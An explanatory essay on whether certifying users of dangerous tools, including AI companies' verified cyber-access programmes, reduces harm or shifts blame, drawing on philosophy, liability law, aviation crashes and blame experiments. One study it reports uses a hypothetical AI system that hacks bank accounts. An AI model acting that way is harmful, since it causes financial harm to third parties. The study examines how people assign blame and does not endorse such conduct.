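# Does certifying the users of powerful tools reduce harm or move the blame?

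## What is user certification, and what does it mean to shift responsibility?

User certification is the practice of checking people or organisations against stated conditions before they may buy or use something that could do serious harm. Governments check pilots, pharmacists and radio amateurs, and in some places gun buyers. In 2026, companies that build the most capable AI systems began to check some of their customers too, mainly people who work in computer security. These checks are usually meant to prevent harm. Whether or not their designers intend it, they also make it easier to blame users for whatever happens after they have signed a form, passed a test or shown a passport.

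### Credentials, licences, certification and registration

A credential is proof, checked by someone other than the user, that a person or organisation meets stated conditions for using a tool. Francis Neric, writing for the American College of Sports Medicine, uses the word more narrowly, for certification, licensure, registration and educational certificates that recognise knowledge, skill or competence. The wider sense also includes identity and criminal record checks, which don't measure skill.

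A licence is a credential that the law requires before anyone may buy or use the tool. Certification is a finding by a public or private body that a user has met a standard, whether or not the law requires that finding. Registration is weaker than either because the user only puts a name and address on a list, and the keeper of the list cannot refuse the entry.

Official usage is often narrower, and job titles can mislead. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US state governments, uses "certification" only for voluntary schemes, in which anyone may do the work but only certificate holders may use the title "certified". A certificate that people must have to do the work lawfully is in effect a licence. The association therefore counts the "certified nurse aide" certificate as a licence, because aides in the United States cannot work in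 a federally regulated nursing home without it. American pilots must also by law hold a "certificate".

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) thought that certification could do nearly everything people wanted from mandatory licences. He argued that customers who can see who holds a certificate and still choose someone without one have no grounds for complaint. He also expected the members of any licensed trade to take control of the licensing board and use it to keep competitors out. But he took one argument for licences seriously, which was that incompetent work can harm people other than the customer, as when a physician sets off an epidemic.

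Most dangerous tools fall under that exception. Someone whose house is hit by an aircraft never chose the pilot and could not ask for a certificate. Voluntary certification protects such a person only if suppliers refuse to serve anyone without it. AI companies now do this for some capabilities. No law requires their credential, but a customer who fails the check cannot get the capability from that company.

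### Four ways a scheme can reduce harm

Whoever runs a certification scheme can use it to vet users, teach them, make them traceable and revoke their access. Each of these functions guards against a different kind of harm, and few schemes perform all four equally well.

Vetting means checking who users are and what they have done. It helps if past conduct predicts misuse and if people who fail cannot easily get the tool somewhere else. The certifier also has to ask about the right things. Friedman cites an example from the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, a 1952 Texas statute that made applicants for a pharmacist's licence swear they were not communists. Such an oath is an attestation, a user's signed statement that a condition is met, which the certifier may never check.

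Training people and then testing them helps prevent accidents caused by ignorance. It does nothing to stop people who intend harm, and it may make them better at causing it. Skills also fade, and knowledge becomes outdated. Friedman objected that a patient can learn little about a physician today from an examination the physician passed twenty or thirty years ago.

Traceability means that somebody can find the user afterwards. Friedman's example was a taxi driver who might rob a passenger at night. If every driver is on a list and every cab displays a number, a robbed passenger only has to remember the number for the driver to be found. This works without vetting or training the drivers. It fails when the driver is using somebody else's cab, and it does little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack or leave the country soon after.

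Withdrawing certification limits a user's second harm rather than the first, and how well it works depends on the tool. A state that cancels a gun permit still has to recover the guns the holder already owns. A pilot without a valid certificate can still start an engine. An AI company that runs its models on its own computers receives every request, so it can cut off a user at once. It can't do this with models whose files it has released for download.

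### The systems to compare

Four older licensing systems offer a record of results, and they lean on different functions.

The US Federal Aviation Administration issues pilot certificates to people who have flown a minimum number of hours and passed a written test and a flight test. It can suspend or revoke a certificate. Pilot certification serves all four functions, but its main function is teaching.

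Gun purchase permits, which some US states require, are mainly a form of vetting. The buyer applies, usually to the police, who check for a criminal record and other grounds for refusal. Some of these states also require a safety course.

Pharmacists must complete a degree, pass examinations and hold a licence from a state board, which can discipline them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in 2015 nearly three-quarters of workers in healthcare practitioner and technical jobs, the group that includes pharmacists, held a licence. Unlike pilots and gun buyers, pharmacists handle dangerous drugs for other people, and part of their job is to refuse some requests.

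Radio amateurs take a multiple-choice examination on electronics and radio operating rules. The Federal Communications Commission then gives each one a call sign, which they must transmit at regular intervals. The usual harm is interference with other people's signals, and the call sign makes it easy to identify who caused it.

The AI schemes are much newer. In a verified access programme, an AI company loosens some safeguards for users it has checked. OpenAI opened one as a pilot on 5 February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), and Anthropic runs the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Both companies check the person because the request alone often doesn't show what the user intends. As OpenAI noted, "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a program or from someone planning to break into it.

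A 2024 proposal on an internet forum took the opposite approach. It called for an "AI driver's licence" that anyone using an advanced AI system would legally need. Applicants would study safety and ethics online for roughly five to twelve hours and sit an exam. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit the issuers. Suppliers would have to check that each customer held a licence, and both sides would face penalties for ignoring the rule.

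The companies vet users but do not teach them, and the driver's licence would do the reverse. Its proposers decided against background checks because of the cost and delay, yet they named malicious use as one of the two risks the licence would address most. A short course would do little to stop malicious users, who could pass the exam like anybody else. The proposers also conceded that users could turn to AI systems abroad.

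The scope of the licence is also hard to set. Nebraska's test for when to license an occupation, which the National Governors Association reproduces, includes two conditions that AI use meets poorly: legislators must be able to define the licensed acts clearly, and the acts must not be mostly things the general public already does. People use the same AI system to draft letters and to write software. The proposal set the scope using the "high-risk" category of the European Union's AI Act, but that category depends largely on a system's purpose, such as sorting job applicants, so a general-purpose model that is good at hacking could fall outside it.

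### What "responsible" can mean

H. L. A. Hart, an English philosopher of law, told a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He always said the winter storms were responsible for the wreck. Courts found him responsible in criminal and civil proceedings, and he remained morally responsible for the deaths. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* sorts Hart's uses of the word into role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own conduct.

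For dangerous tools it is most useful to keep apart the following:

- causing a harm, which is a matter of what led to what;
- being to blame for it, which requires some fault, such as malice or carelessness;
- being legally liable for it, which means that a court can order payment or punishment;
- having a duty to prevent it, which exists before anything has gone wrong.

A person or company can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. An insurer may have to pay for a crash it did not cause. A gun dealer who skips a required check has broken a duty even if the buyer never fires a shot. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener discusses a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the death and had a duty to guard against such accidents, but he is not to blame. Kiener argues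 that he must still answer for it. The parents may ask him to explain what happened and what care he took, and it would be callous of him to shrug it off as bad luck.

A credential can change how much responsibility the user bears and how much the supplier bears, and the two changes need not match. Suppose builders must now pass a safety course before buying explosives from a firm, and one of them brings down a wall on a neighbour. A builder who ignored what the course taught is more to blame than an untrained one would have been. If the firm relied in good faith on a course that really does screen out careless builders, it sold more carefully than before, and some responsibility has moved from supplier to user. If the firm knew that everyone passes and that its detonators are faulty, it is as much to blame as before, so the total responsibility has grown.

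Moral blame has no fixed total, so one party can take on more without another having less. In Kiener's account of a crash by a self-driving vehicle, the engineers, the testers, the compliance staff and the user may all have to answer for the same death. Damages, however, must add up to the victim's loss. Most US states use some form of comparative fault, in which the court divides the blame for a harm among the parties in percentages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*. Because the percentages add up to a hundred, raising the user's share lowers someone else's, even if an onlooker would say that the supplier had behaved just as badly as before.

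### Who ends up with the loss

For example, a user with $100,000 causes $1 million in harm with a powerful tool. The supplier has ample funds. A court assigns 70% of the fault to the user and 30% to the supplier.

How much the victim receives also depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, each party owes only its own percentage. The supplier pays its $300,000, the user owes $700,000 but can pay only $100,000, and the victim collects $400,000. If the court instead assigns 90% of the responsibility to the user because the user held a credential, the supplier pays only $100,000, the user still has only $100,000 to pay, and the victim collects $200,000.

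Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one responsible party, and here receives the full $1 million in both cases.

| Rule | Fault, user/supplier | User pays | Supplier pays | Victim is left with a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | 70/30 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Several | 90/10 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint and several | 70/30 | $100,000 | $900,000 | nothing |
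| Joint and several | 90/10 | $100,000 | $900,000 | nothing |

The credential shifted twenty points of blame to the user, but the user paid no more than before. Under several liability, the victim bore the whole cost of that shift. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) state the general rule in *Joint Tortfeasors* that when one party cannot pay and liability is several, the injured person bears the full shortfall. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can sue the user for what it paid beyond its own share, but that right is worthless if the user has no money left.

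The victim can collect the full $1 million only by winning against the supplier. If the credential persuades the court that the supplier was not at fault, the victim collects only the user's $100,000 under either rule. Kornhauser and Revesz similarly argue that, even under joint and several liability, the victim often bears part of the shortfall once one accounts for settlements and the chance of winning against the poor defendant but losing to the rich one.

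Many states also mix the two rules. In Texas, defendants pay only their own percentage unless they are 50% or more responsible, according to *Joint and Several Liability* by the American Tort Reform Association, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits. A small shift of blame can matter a great deal near such a threshold. A supplier found 55% responsible could have to cover everything the user cannot pay, and the victim would be fully compensated. At 45%, the supplier would owe $450,000 and the victim would collect $550,000.

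How the loss is divided can also affect how much harm occurs. Kornhauser and Revesz model two firms that dump waste at one landfill, one with no money and one with plenty. Under several liability, the rich firm pays only for its share of the damage, so it dumps more than it would if it had to pay for everything. A supplier whose expected share drops from 30% to 10% has a similar reason to spend less on safeguards. The effect can reverse when the better-off firm has only moderate funds, because liability for the whole loss may then be so far beyond its means that it stops taking care altogether.

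Any scheme therefore raises two questions. The first is whether harm fell compared with what would have happened without the credential. Counts of crashes, deaths and dispensing errors are evidence on this. The second is whether responsibility moved, leaving the supplier with less, or whether the user took on more without reducing the supplier's share. The evidence here includes statutes, verdicts, contracts and disciplinary records, as well as who bore the loss, as in the $1 million example.

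## Does a credential make the user more to blame and the supplier less?

Whether a credential moves moral blame from supplier to user depends on what makes each of them blameworthy in the first place.

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Aristotle treated force and ignorance as excuses. A man lacks control over a shot if somebody jogs his arm as he fires. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial does not know she is doing so, though she may still deserve blame if a careful nurse would have caught the mistake.

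A credential affects blame mainly through what the user knows. A builder who has passed a course on explosives can no longer plead ignorance of what it covered. She has also accepted a role with duties that an ordinary buyer lacks, like the sea captain in Hart's example. Training may give her more control over how she handles explosives, but it won't fix a faulty detonator.

A credential may leave the supplier's blame unchanged. Suppose a firm knows that roughly one customer in a thousand will misuse its product. If the credential doesn't screen those people out, the firm foresees as much misuse as before and profits from the same sales. A real check can even increase the supplier's responsibility, because a firm that has read a customer's record and stated purpose can no longer say it had no way of knowing.

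### The argument that a free choice shields the supplier

Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré gave the best-known reason for thinking that blame does move. In *Causation in the Law* (1959) they argued that people trace a harm back until they reach a human act that was free, deliberate and informed, and usually stop there. If a man borrows an axe and murders his neighbour with it, he caused the death and the lender only made it possible. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) notes that later experiments confirmed that people tend to single out free and deliberate acts in this way.

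This argument applies readily to credentials. An untrained buyer may not fully understand the danger, but training provides that understanding. If a user understood the danger and chose to cause the harm, the harm looks like that user's doing alone.

The argument applies to deliberate harm, though. A user's carelessness doesn't normally break the causal link between the supplier and the harm, so the argument protects suppliers least in accidents, which training is supposed to prevent. Hart and Honoré also accepted that people can be responsible for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. In a 1948 English case, a decorator left a house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The decorator was liable even though the thief acted freely, because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. A supplier whose job includes keeping a tool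 away from dangerous people is in much the same position.

### The argument that blame does not run out

The idea that a guiltier user must mean a less guilty supplier assumes there is a fixed amount of blame to divide between them. Derek Parfit criticized a similar way of counting in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, four people on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. If each of the four rescuers gets credit for a quarter of the miners, that person should stay, since twenty-five is more than ten. But then ten people die unnecessarily, because the fifth rescuer would have filled the gap. Parfit was writing about which acts are right, which is a separate question from blame, but the same caution applies, because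 dividing an outcome by the number of contributors doesn't measure what any one of them did.

Another of Parfit's cases bears on a common excuse of suppliers, that the buyer would have got the tool somewhere else. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the man died, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

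Michael Zimmerman argued in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) that when several people freely and knowingly bring about a harm together, each can be fully responsible for it. A gang that recruits a tenth member doesn't reduce everyone's guilt.

Suppliers are rarely equal partners in what their customers do, so Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) fits them better. It separates the principal wrongdoer from people who contribute to the wrong. Contributors are to blame if they helped freely and knew, or should have known, that they were helping, even if they didn't want the harm. How much they are to blame depends on such things as how bad the wrong was and how much their help mattered. On this account the user's guilt doesn't reduce the supplier's and if anything increases it, since helping with a murder is worse than helping with a theft.

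Someone who believes that credentials shift blame can accept all of this and still say that a supplier who checks its customers behaves better than one who doesn't. This claim is about the supplier's own conduct, and whether it is true depends on how good the check is.

### Two firms and one buyer

In a hypothetical case, two firms sell the same fumigant, a gas that kills rats and people. The careful firm phones the licensing board, matches the licence to the buyer's passport, asks which building he will treat and refuses orders that don't make sense. The sham firm's website has a field for a licence number, which its managers know will accept any string of digits. A man buys the gas and murders his business partner with it.

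Suppose he bought from the careful firm, with a genuine licence, a clean record and a plausible job. On Hart and Honoré's view, he caused the death, and the firm had taken reasonable precautions against people like him. On Lepora and Goodin's view, the firm neither knew nor should have known that it was helping a murderer. The firm is then hardly to blame, though it may still owe the family an explanation, as Kiener argued about the lorry driver.

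Now suppose he bought from the sham firm with an invented number. He acted just as freely and is just as guilty, but the firm failed to make the check it was supposed to make, and its managers should have foreseen who might buy as a result. Its form may have made things worse if landlords and police took fewer precautions because they believed somebody was checking. The difference in blame between the two firms therefore comes entirely from what each of them did.

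The case is harder if the murderer really does hold a licence but buys from the sham firm, which never checks it. A proper check would have let him through, so the firm's negligence made no difference to this death. Some philosophers would blame the firm as much as if the licence number had been false, because its conduct was the same and only its luck differed. Others would blame it for running a sham but not for the murder. The buyer's genuine licence doesn't count in the firm's favour on either view.

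### LaFollette's conditions for a licence

The careful firm can rely on the licensing board only if the licence is good evidence of competence. In *Licensing Parents*, LaFollette (1980) argues that the state should license parents and sets out conditions for justified licensing. The activity must be potentially harmful to others, and doing it safely must require a competence that not everyone has. Those two conditions make regulation desirable in theory, but it is justified in practice only if there is also a "moderately reliable" way to test for the competence.

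LaFollette argued that a licensing test must be extremely accurate when the possible harm is small and the restriction heavy, but can be much rougher when the possible harm is enormous and the restriction minor. But if the procedure is bad enough, he wrote, the licensing should stop until a better one exists.

LaFollette thought parenting met the conditions at least as clearly as driving or medicine does. Most readers disagree with his conclusion, but several of their objections apply to any licence. One is that people have a right to raise their children, so refusing a licence to a competent parent wrongs that parent. The philosopher S. Matthew Liao takes this view, according to Shields's *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction* (2020). LaFollette answered that the right is conditional, like the right to drive, and that people who fail the test could try again. Shields adds that a child's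 interest in escaping abuse outweighs an adult's interest in being a parent.

Another objection is that screening produces false alarms. LaFollette cited a hospital questionnaire in Nashville that flagged 20% of those interviewed as a risk group, who went on to have four to five times as many major breakdowns in their relations with their children over the next year. If the rate was five in a hundred for the flagged group and one in a hundred for everyone else, then among 1,000 applicants the test would flag 200, of whom 10 would have a breakdown, and pass 800, of whom 8 would. Refusing the flagged group would prevent 10 of the 18 breakdowns but turn away 190 people who would have managed. The legal scholars Michael Wald and Michael Sandmire, whom Shields discusses, argued that any test for something rare will have this problem. Their argument would also apply to screening for deliberate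 misuse of dangerous tools, which is rare too.

Shields thinks the most serious objection to licensing parents concerns the people who run the scheme. Governments in Australia and Canada took Indigenous children from their families based on official judgments about who was fit to raise them. LaFollette had replied that officials were no more likely to abuse a parenting test than a driving test, and that rejected applicants could appeal, but this history makes his reply hard to accept in the case of parents. Someone refused a credential for a fumigant or a software tool has less at stake, but a certifier can still turn people away for bad reasons.

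LaFollette's conditions all concern protecting third parties. None of them excuses the supplier once a user has passed the test, and a sham check does not meet the reliability condition.

### When the licence holder has little control

Many licence holders supervise a machine that does most of the work. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that such people often take the blame for failures they could barely influence. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

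One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the crew in control. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators listed several causes, including how the aircraft's systems gave feedback to the crew, but American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

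Elish traces part of the misplaced blame to certification. An autopilot counts as working properly so long as it gives the human pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The pilot's licence adds to the blame because it attests to a skill that long hours of watching an autopilot erode, and American rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the flight. Neither of the two junior pilots on Flight 447 had much experience of aircraft without heavy automation.

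Her argument has limits, some of which she states herself. The pilots on Flight 447 had enough information to recover, and their actions helped cause the crash. The operator also doesn't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the maker's software was blamed. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and by the time the press took up the story, months of investigation had already implicated the manufacturer.

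Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the crews were still blamed early on. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the pilots had not completely followed procedures, and at a congressional hearing in May Representative Sam Graves said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

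Indonesia's investigators reported in October 2019 that nine factors had combined to cause the first crash, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, the missing documentation, poor maintenance and mistakes by the crew. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, along with weak federal oversight, had led to both disasters. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS for the second crash in their final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the software had set off the emergency, but argued that the crew could have recovered by using existing procedures.

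By the two conditions of blame, the first crew had a strong excuse. Their licences certified their knowledge of an aircraft that Boeing had described to them incompletely, so they could not have known what they were fighting. The second crew had the emergency bulletin that Boeing issued after the first crash, so they had less excuse for not knowing. How much control anyone had in those few minutes is still an open question.

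### How people actually assign blame

Elish worked from press coverage and accident reports. Psychologists have since tested whether ordinary people blame the human more than the machine. In five studies led by Awad and Levine (2020), Americans read about a car that kills a pedestrian. A human and a machine share the driving, one as the main driver and the other as a backup who should step in. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one, but when both did, they blamed the human more. The table gives the difference in blame on a scale of 0 to 100.

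| Study | What participants read | Participants analysed | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Short descriptions | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The direction was the same every time, but the gap in the best sample was less than three points. The first study is more telling for suppliers because having a responsible person on hand made the car and its maker look better. Participants rated the machine's blame at 68 when it filled both driving roles, but at 57 or 53 for the same error when a human filled one of them.

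Other researchers got different results. The Society for Risk Analysis reports in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* that Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues found people blamed the automated system and its manufacturer more than the driver. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than cars driven by humans, however hard the situation was. In the first two of the three studies in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blamed whichever agent broke a norm, whether human or machine. These results make a general bias against humans doubtful.

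There is better evidence that people make little allowance for lack of control. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a story in which a car suddenly hands control to its driver, who fails to prevent a crash. Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver was either attentive or had been distracted, for a short or long time, by choice or because his mind wandered. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they still held him mostly responsible, rating the manufacturer's responsibility about 56 points lower. Blame did not shift to the manufacturer as the driver's ability fell. Carmakers encourage this view through terms of use that require drivers to stay ready to take over.

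Carro and Lagnado come close to testing whether people blame the supplier less when they blame the user more. Their British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts and rated each party separately, so the scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total. When the user had only asked the system to make money, participants gave the user about 50 points of blame and the AI 74. When the user had ordered the hacking, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47. A later study added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Blame ratings for the user fell, most clearly where the user's request had been innocent. People seem to share out blame even when nothing obliges them to, contrary to what Zimmerman would advise.

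The developer, however, got about as much blame when the user was a criminal as when the user was naive. That doesn't fit the idea that a user's free and malicious choice shields the supplier from blame. But the developer had also behaved worse in the criminal's story, releasing the system after tests had shown that it could attack banks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the user's choice.

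Jurors must divide 100% of the blame, and they can't assign any of it to a machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases about harm involving AI. At first, participants could blame the victim, the user, the company offering the system, or the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some blame to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

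Three participants each first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then redistributed the AI's share differently. One gave it all to the company. Another scaled up the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, which left the company with less blame than before. Across the 97 cases in which someone had blamed the AI, the victim or user absorbed some of its share in 73%. That figure includes cases of proportional scaling. After the researchers allowed for this, the victim or user still gained blame in 27%.

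None of these four teams varied whether the user held a credential, so none directly tested whether people blame licence holders more than novices. Two of their findings suggest that skill alone matters less than one might expect. Beckers and colleagues found that a driver's perceived ability had no significant effect on the responsibility people gave him. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the car studies, that judgments of competence did not explain who got the blame.

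Duty may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the parties in each case by whether participants thought they had an obligation to prevent the harm, the capacity to prevent it, or both. The higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with about 58% if fault had been divided at random. A licence typically adds an obligation and is evidence of capacity, so it should raise its holder's rank. However, the ranking was a poor predictor of how much fault each party received.

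Blame also depends on who is judging. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of patient-safety incidents, people with expertise in safety assigned less responsibility to healthcare staff than the public or other staff did. Licensed professionals can probably expect harsher judgment from a jury or their own colleagues than from an accident investigator.

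## When does the law excuse a maker or seller because the user was qualified?

Some suits against suppliers end before jurors can divide up the blame, because a judge rules that a user with the right training didn't need a warning from the maker.

### The technician who should have known

William Keith Johnson repaired air conditioners in California. He had completed a year-long course, passed a five-part exam and obtained the "universal" certificate of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the highest it gives in his trade. Federal law requires that certificate for work on large commercial systems. In 2002 he brazed the pipes of a unit at a bank, which means he joined them with heat. The pipes had held R-22, a common refrigerant that a flame can break down into phosgene, a poisonous gas. Johnson said that gas from jobs like this one had scarred his lungs, and he sued American Standard,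 which had made part of the unit in 1965, for failing to warn him.

The plaintiff in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008) lost without a trial. The Supreme Court of California unanimously adopted the sophisticated user doctrine, under which a maker need not warn users who should already know the danger from their training.

The test is objective, so judges ask what people in the user's trade generally know, not what this particular user knew. Johnson said he had never heard of phosgene. Since 1997 he had received a safety data sheet every time he bought R-22, and he said he had read it without understanding that he must not heat the refrigerant. When he smelled phosgene's odour of fresh-cut grass, he kept working. His ignorance did not help him, because the EPA expects certified technicians to understand what refrigerants turn into at high temperatures, and its study guide mentions the danger.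 His own expert witness testified that technicians knew of the risk, or should have, as early as 1965.

The court explained that a maker cannot find out which technicians misread their manuals or forgot what they learned. It said that people who present themselves as trained are "saying to the world" that they have the knowledge of their trade, and that the maker shouldn't have to pay if they don't. The judges also worried that people who see warnings about everything stop reading them.

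The certificate mattered as evidence of what technicians learn. Other courts have excused makers when the user had experience but no comparable certificate. In a Michigan case that the California judges cited, a scaffolding maker did not have to teach safe rigging to a professional painter who had done it before. By the same reasoning, a certificate does little to excuse a maker when the exam leaves out the danger and the trade doesn't know about it.

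The court measured the trade's knowledge at the time of the injury, so a maker that sold a product without a warning can benefit if users learn of the danger after the sale but before the injury. California also applies the defence under strict liability, where a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Federal judges applying Michigan and New Jersey law had allowed it only in negligence cases. The California court did not decide whether a victim can defeat the defence by showing that the maker could foresee misuse by qualified people.

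Johnson's certificate settled who would bear the cost of his illness, but it had not kept him safe.

### When somebody stands between the maker and the victim

Drug makers have a similar defence based on the prescriber's training. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker meets its duty to warn by warning the prescriber, not the patient. Patients cannot lawfully get a prescription drug without a prescriber's approval, and the doctor, unlike the maker, knows about the patient's other illnesses and medicines. Doctors have their own duty to tell patients about serious risks, and patients can sue them if they don't.

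The defence is even stronger when doctors already know the risk. In a 1992 California case, a woman died after doctors fitted her with an intrauterine device. The court found no authority requiring the maker to warn doctors of a risk they already knew about.

Most exceptions apply when no doctor is really making a judgment about the patient. In 1974 a federal appeals court heard the case of a Texas baby who caught polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave her an oral vaccine. No doctor had assessed her, so the court held that the vaccine maker should have made sure a warning reached her parents. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in 1985 that makers of birth control pills must warn women directly, partly because women often choose the pill themselves and may see a doctor about it only once a year. New Jersey's highest court also required direct warnings in 1999, for a contraceptive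 that the maker had advertised to patients, though few other states have followed.

A maker can also lose the defence by promoting a drug so heavily that doctors may disregard its warnings. In 1973 the Supreme Court of California held that a jury could find an antibiotic's maker liable on this ground, even though the company had given doctors the required warnings.

The same court considered asbestos in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). In the 1970s Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's oldest and largest maker of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled Johns-Manville's pipes between 1969 and 1979. Nobody told him the dust could cause cancer, and in 2011 he learned he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville,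 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others.

The trial judge cancelled the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it didn't need to warn a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville. The Supreme Court disagreed. It adopted what it called the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, under which a supplier has to prove two things:

- it warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware of the specific danger or should have been;
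- it actually relied on the buyer to warn the people further along, and it was reasonable to do so.

Special Electric had not shown either. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no evidence that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. At least one of Special Electric's salesmen had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no sign that Special Electric had ever counted on Johns-Manville to pass on a warning. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not even warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

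Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on a buyer to warn users depends on how grave the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could reach the users itself. In an earlier case, a maker of ski bindings told a rental shop that the bindings wouldn't release properly with certain boots. The maker won against an injured skier because it had no good way to reach the shop's customers. A company that deals with every user directly over the internet would find that hard to argue.

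Two of the seven judges thought the test was still too easy. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Ming Chin, argued that a supplier who gives no warning should be excused only if it knows the buyer is aware of the danger, not just that the buyer ought to be. She pointed out that a supplier can warn its own customer at almost no cost by printing a line on the contract or the packaging. One expert at the trial estimated that crocidolite was 500 times as toxic as ordinary asbestos, while another estimated five times.

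To rely on a buyer's credential, a supplier must therefore have looked at it and had some reason to trust it. This deals with the hard version of the fumigant case, at least on warnings, because the sham firm could not claim to have relied on a genuine licence it never looked at.

### Faulty designs and injured bystanders

These doctrines all concern warnings. American law also recognises manufacturing errors and unsafe designs as defects. Training can replace a warning because both give the user the same information, but it can't replace a missing guard on a saw.

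In California a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The user's certificate matters little under the second test. Johnson's suit included a design claim, but it rested on the same missing warning as his other claims and failed with them. If he had shown that American Standard could cheaply have fitted a valve to clear refrigerant from the pipes, his training would not have defeated the claim. The jury in Webb's case rejected his design claim, and the Supreme Court took no position on whether a buyer's expertise could ever be a defence to such a claim.

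A user's qualifications can still reduce what the supplier pays. California has applied comparative fault to defective product cases since 1978, so a jury may assign more of the fault to a trained user who ignored an obvious danger.

A bystander's chance of winning depends on the kind of claim they bring. In 1969 the Supreme Court of California decided a case in which part of a new car's drive system came loose and the car swerved into oncoming traffic. The court held that people in the other car deserved at least as much protection as the buyer, since they had no chance to choose or inspect the new car.

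Bystanders who sue over a missing warning usually lose if the user already knew the danger. In a 1976 California case, a child bought a slingshot at a 7-Eleven and injured another person's eye. The victim sued the shop and the wholesaler because nobody had warned the child. The court dismissed her claim because everybody knows that slingshots are dangerous.

That reasoning is weaker when a trained user should have known the danger but didn't. A label might have reminded him, and the neighbour he injured never claimed to be an expert. Johnson was both the trained user and the victim, so his judges did not have to consider someone in the neighbour's position. Webb was closer to that position, since he had no special training. His claim survived because the supplier had no good reason to trust the expert buyer to protect him. Later in 2016 the same court went further in Kesner and Haver, according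 to *Toxic-tort litigation*, an article for trial lawyers in Advocate Magazine. It held that manufacturers and employers owe a duty of care to people in a worker's household who are exposed to toxic material the worker brings home.

### Guns

American gun makers and dealers have much stronger protection, and it doesn't depend on how qualified the buyer or shooter was. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bars most suits against them in federal or state court over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. To qualify, a company must hold a federal licence as a maker, importer or dealer, although sellers of ammunition need not.

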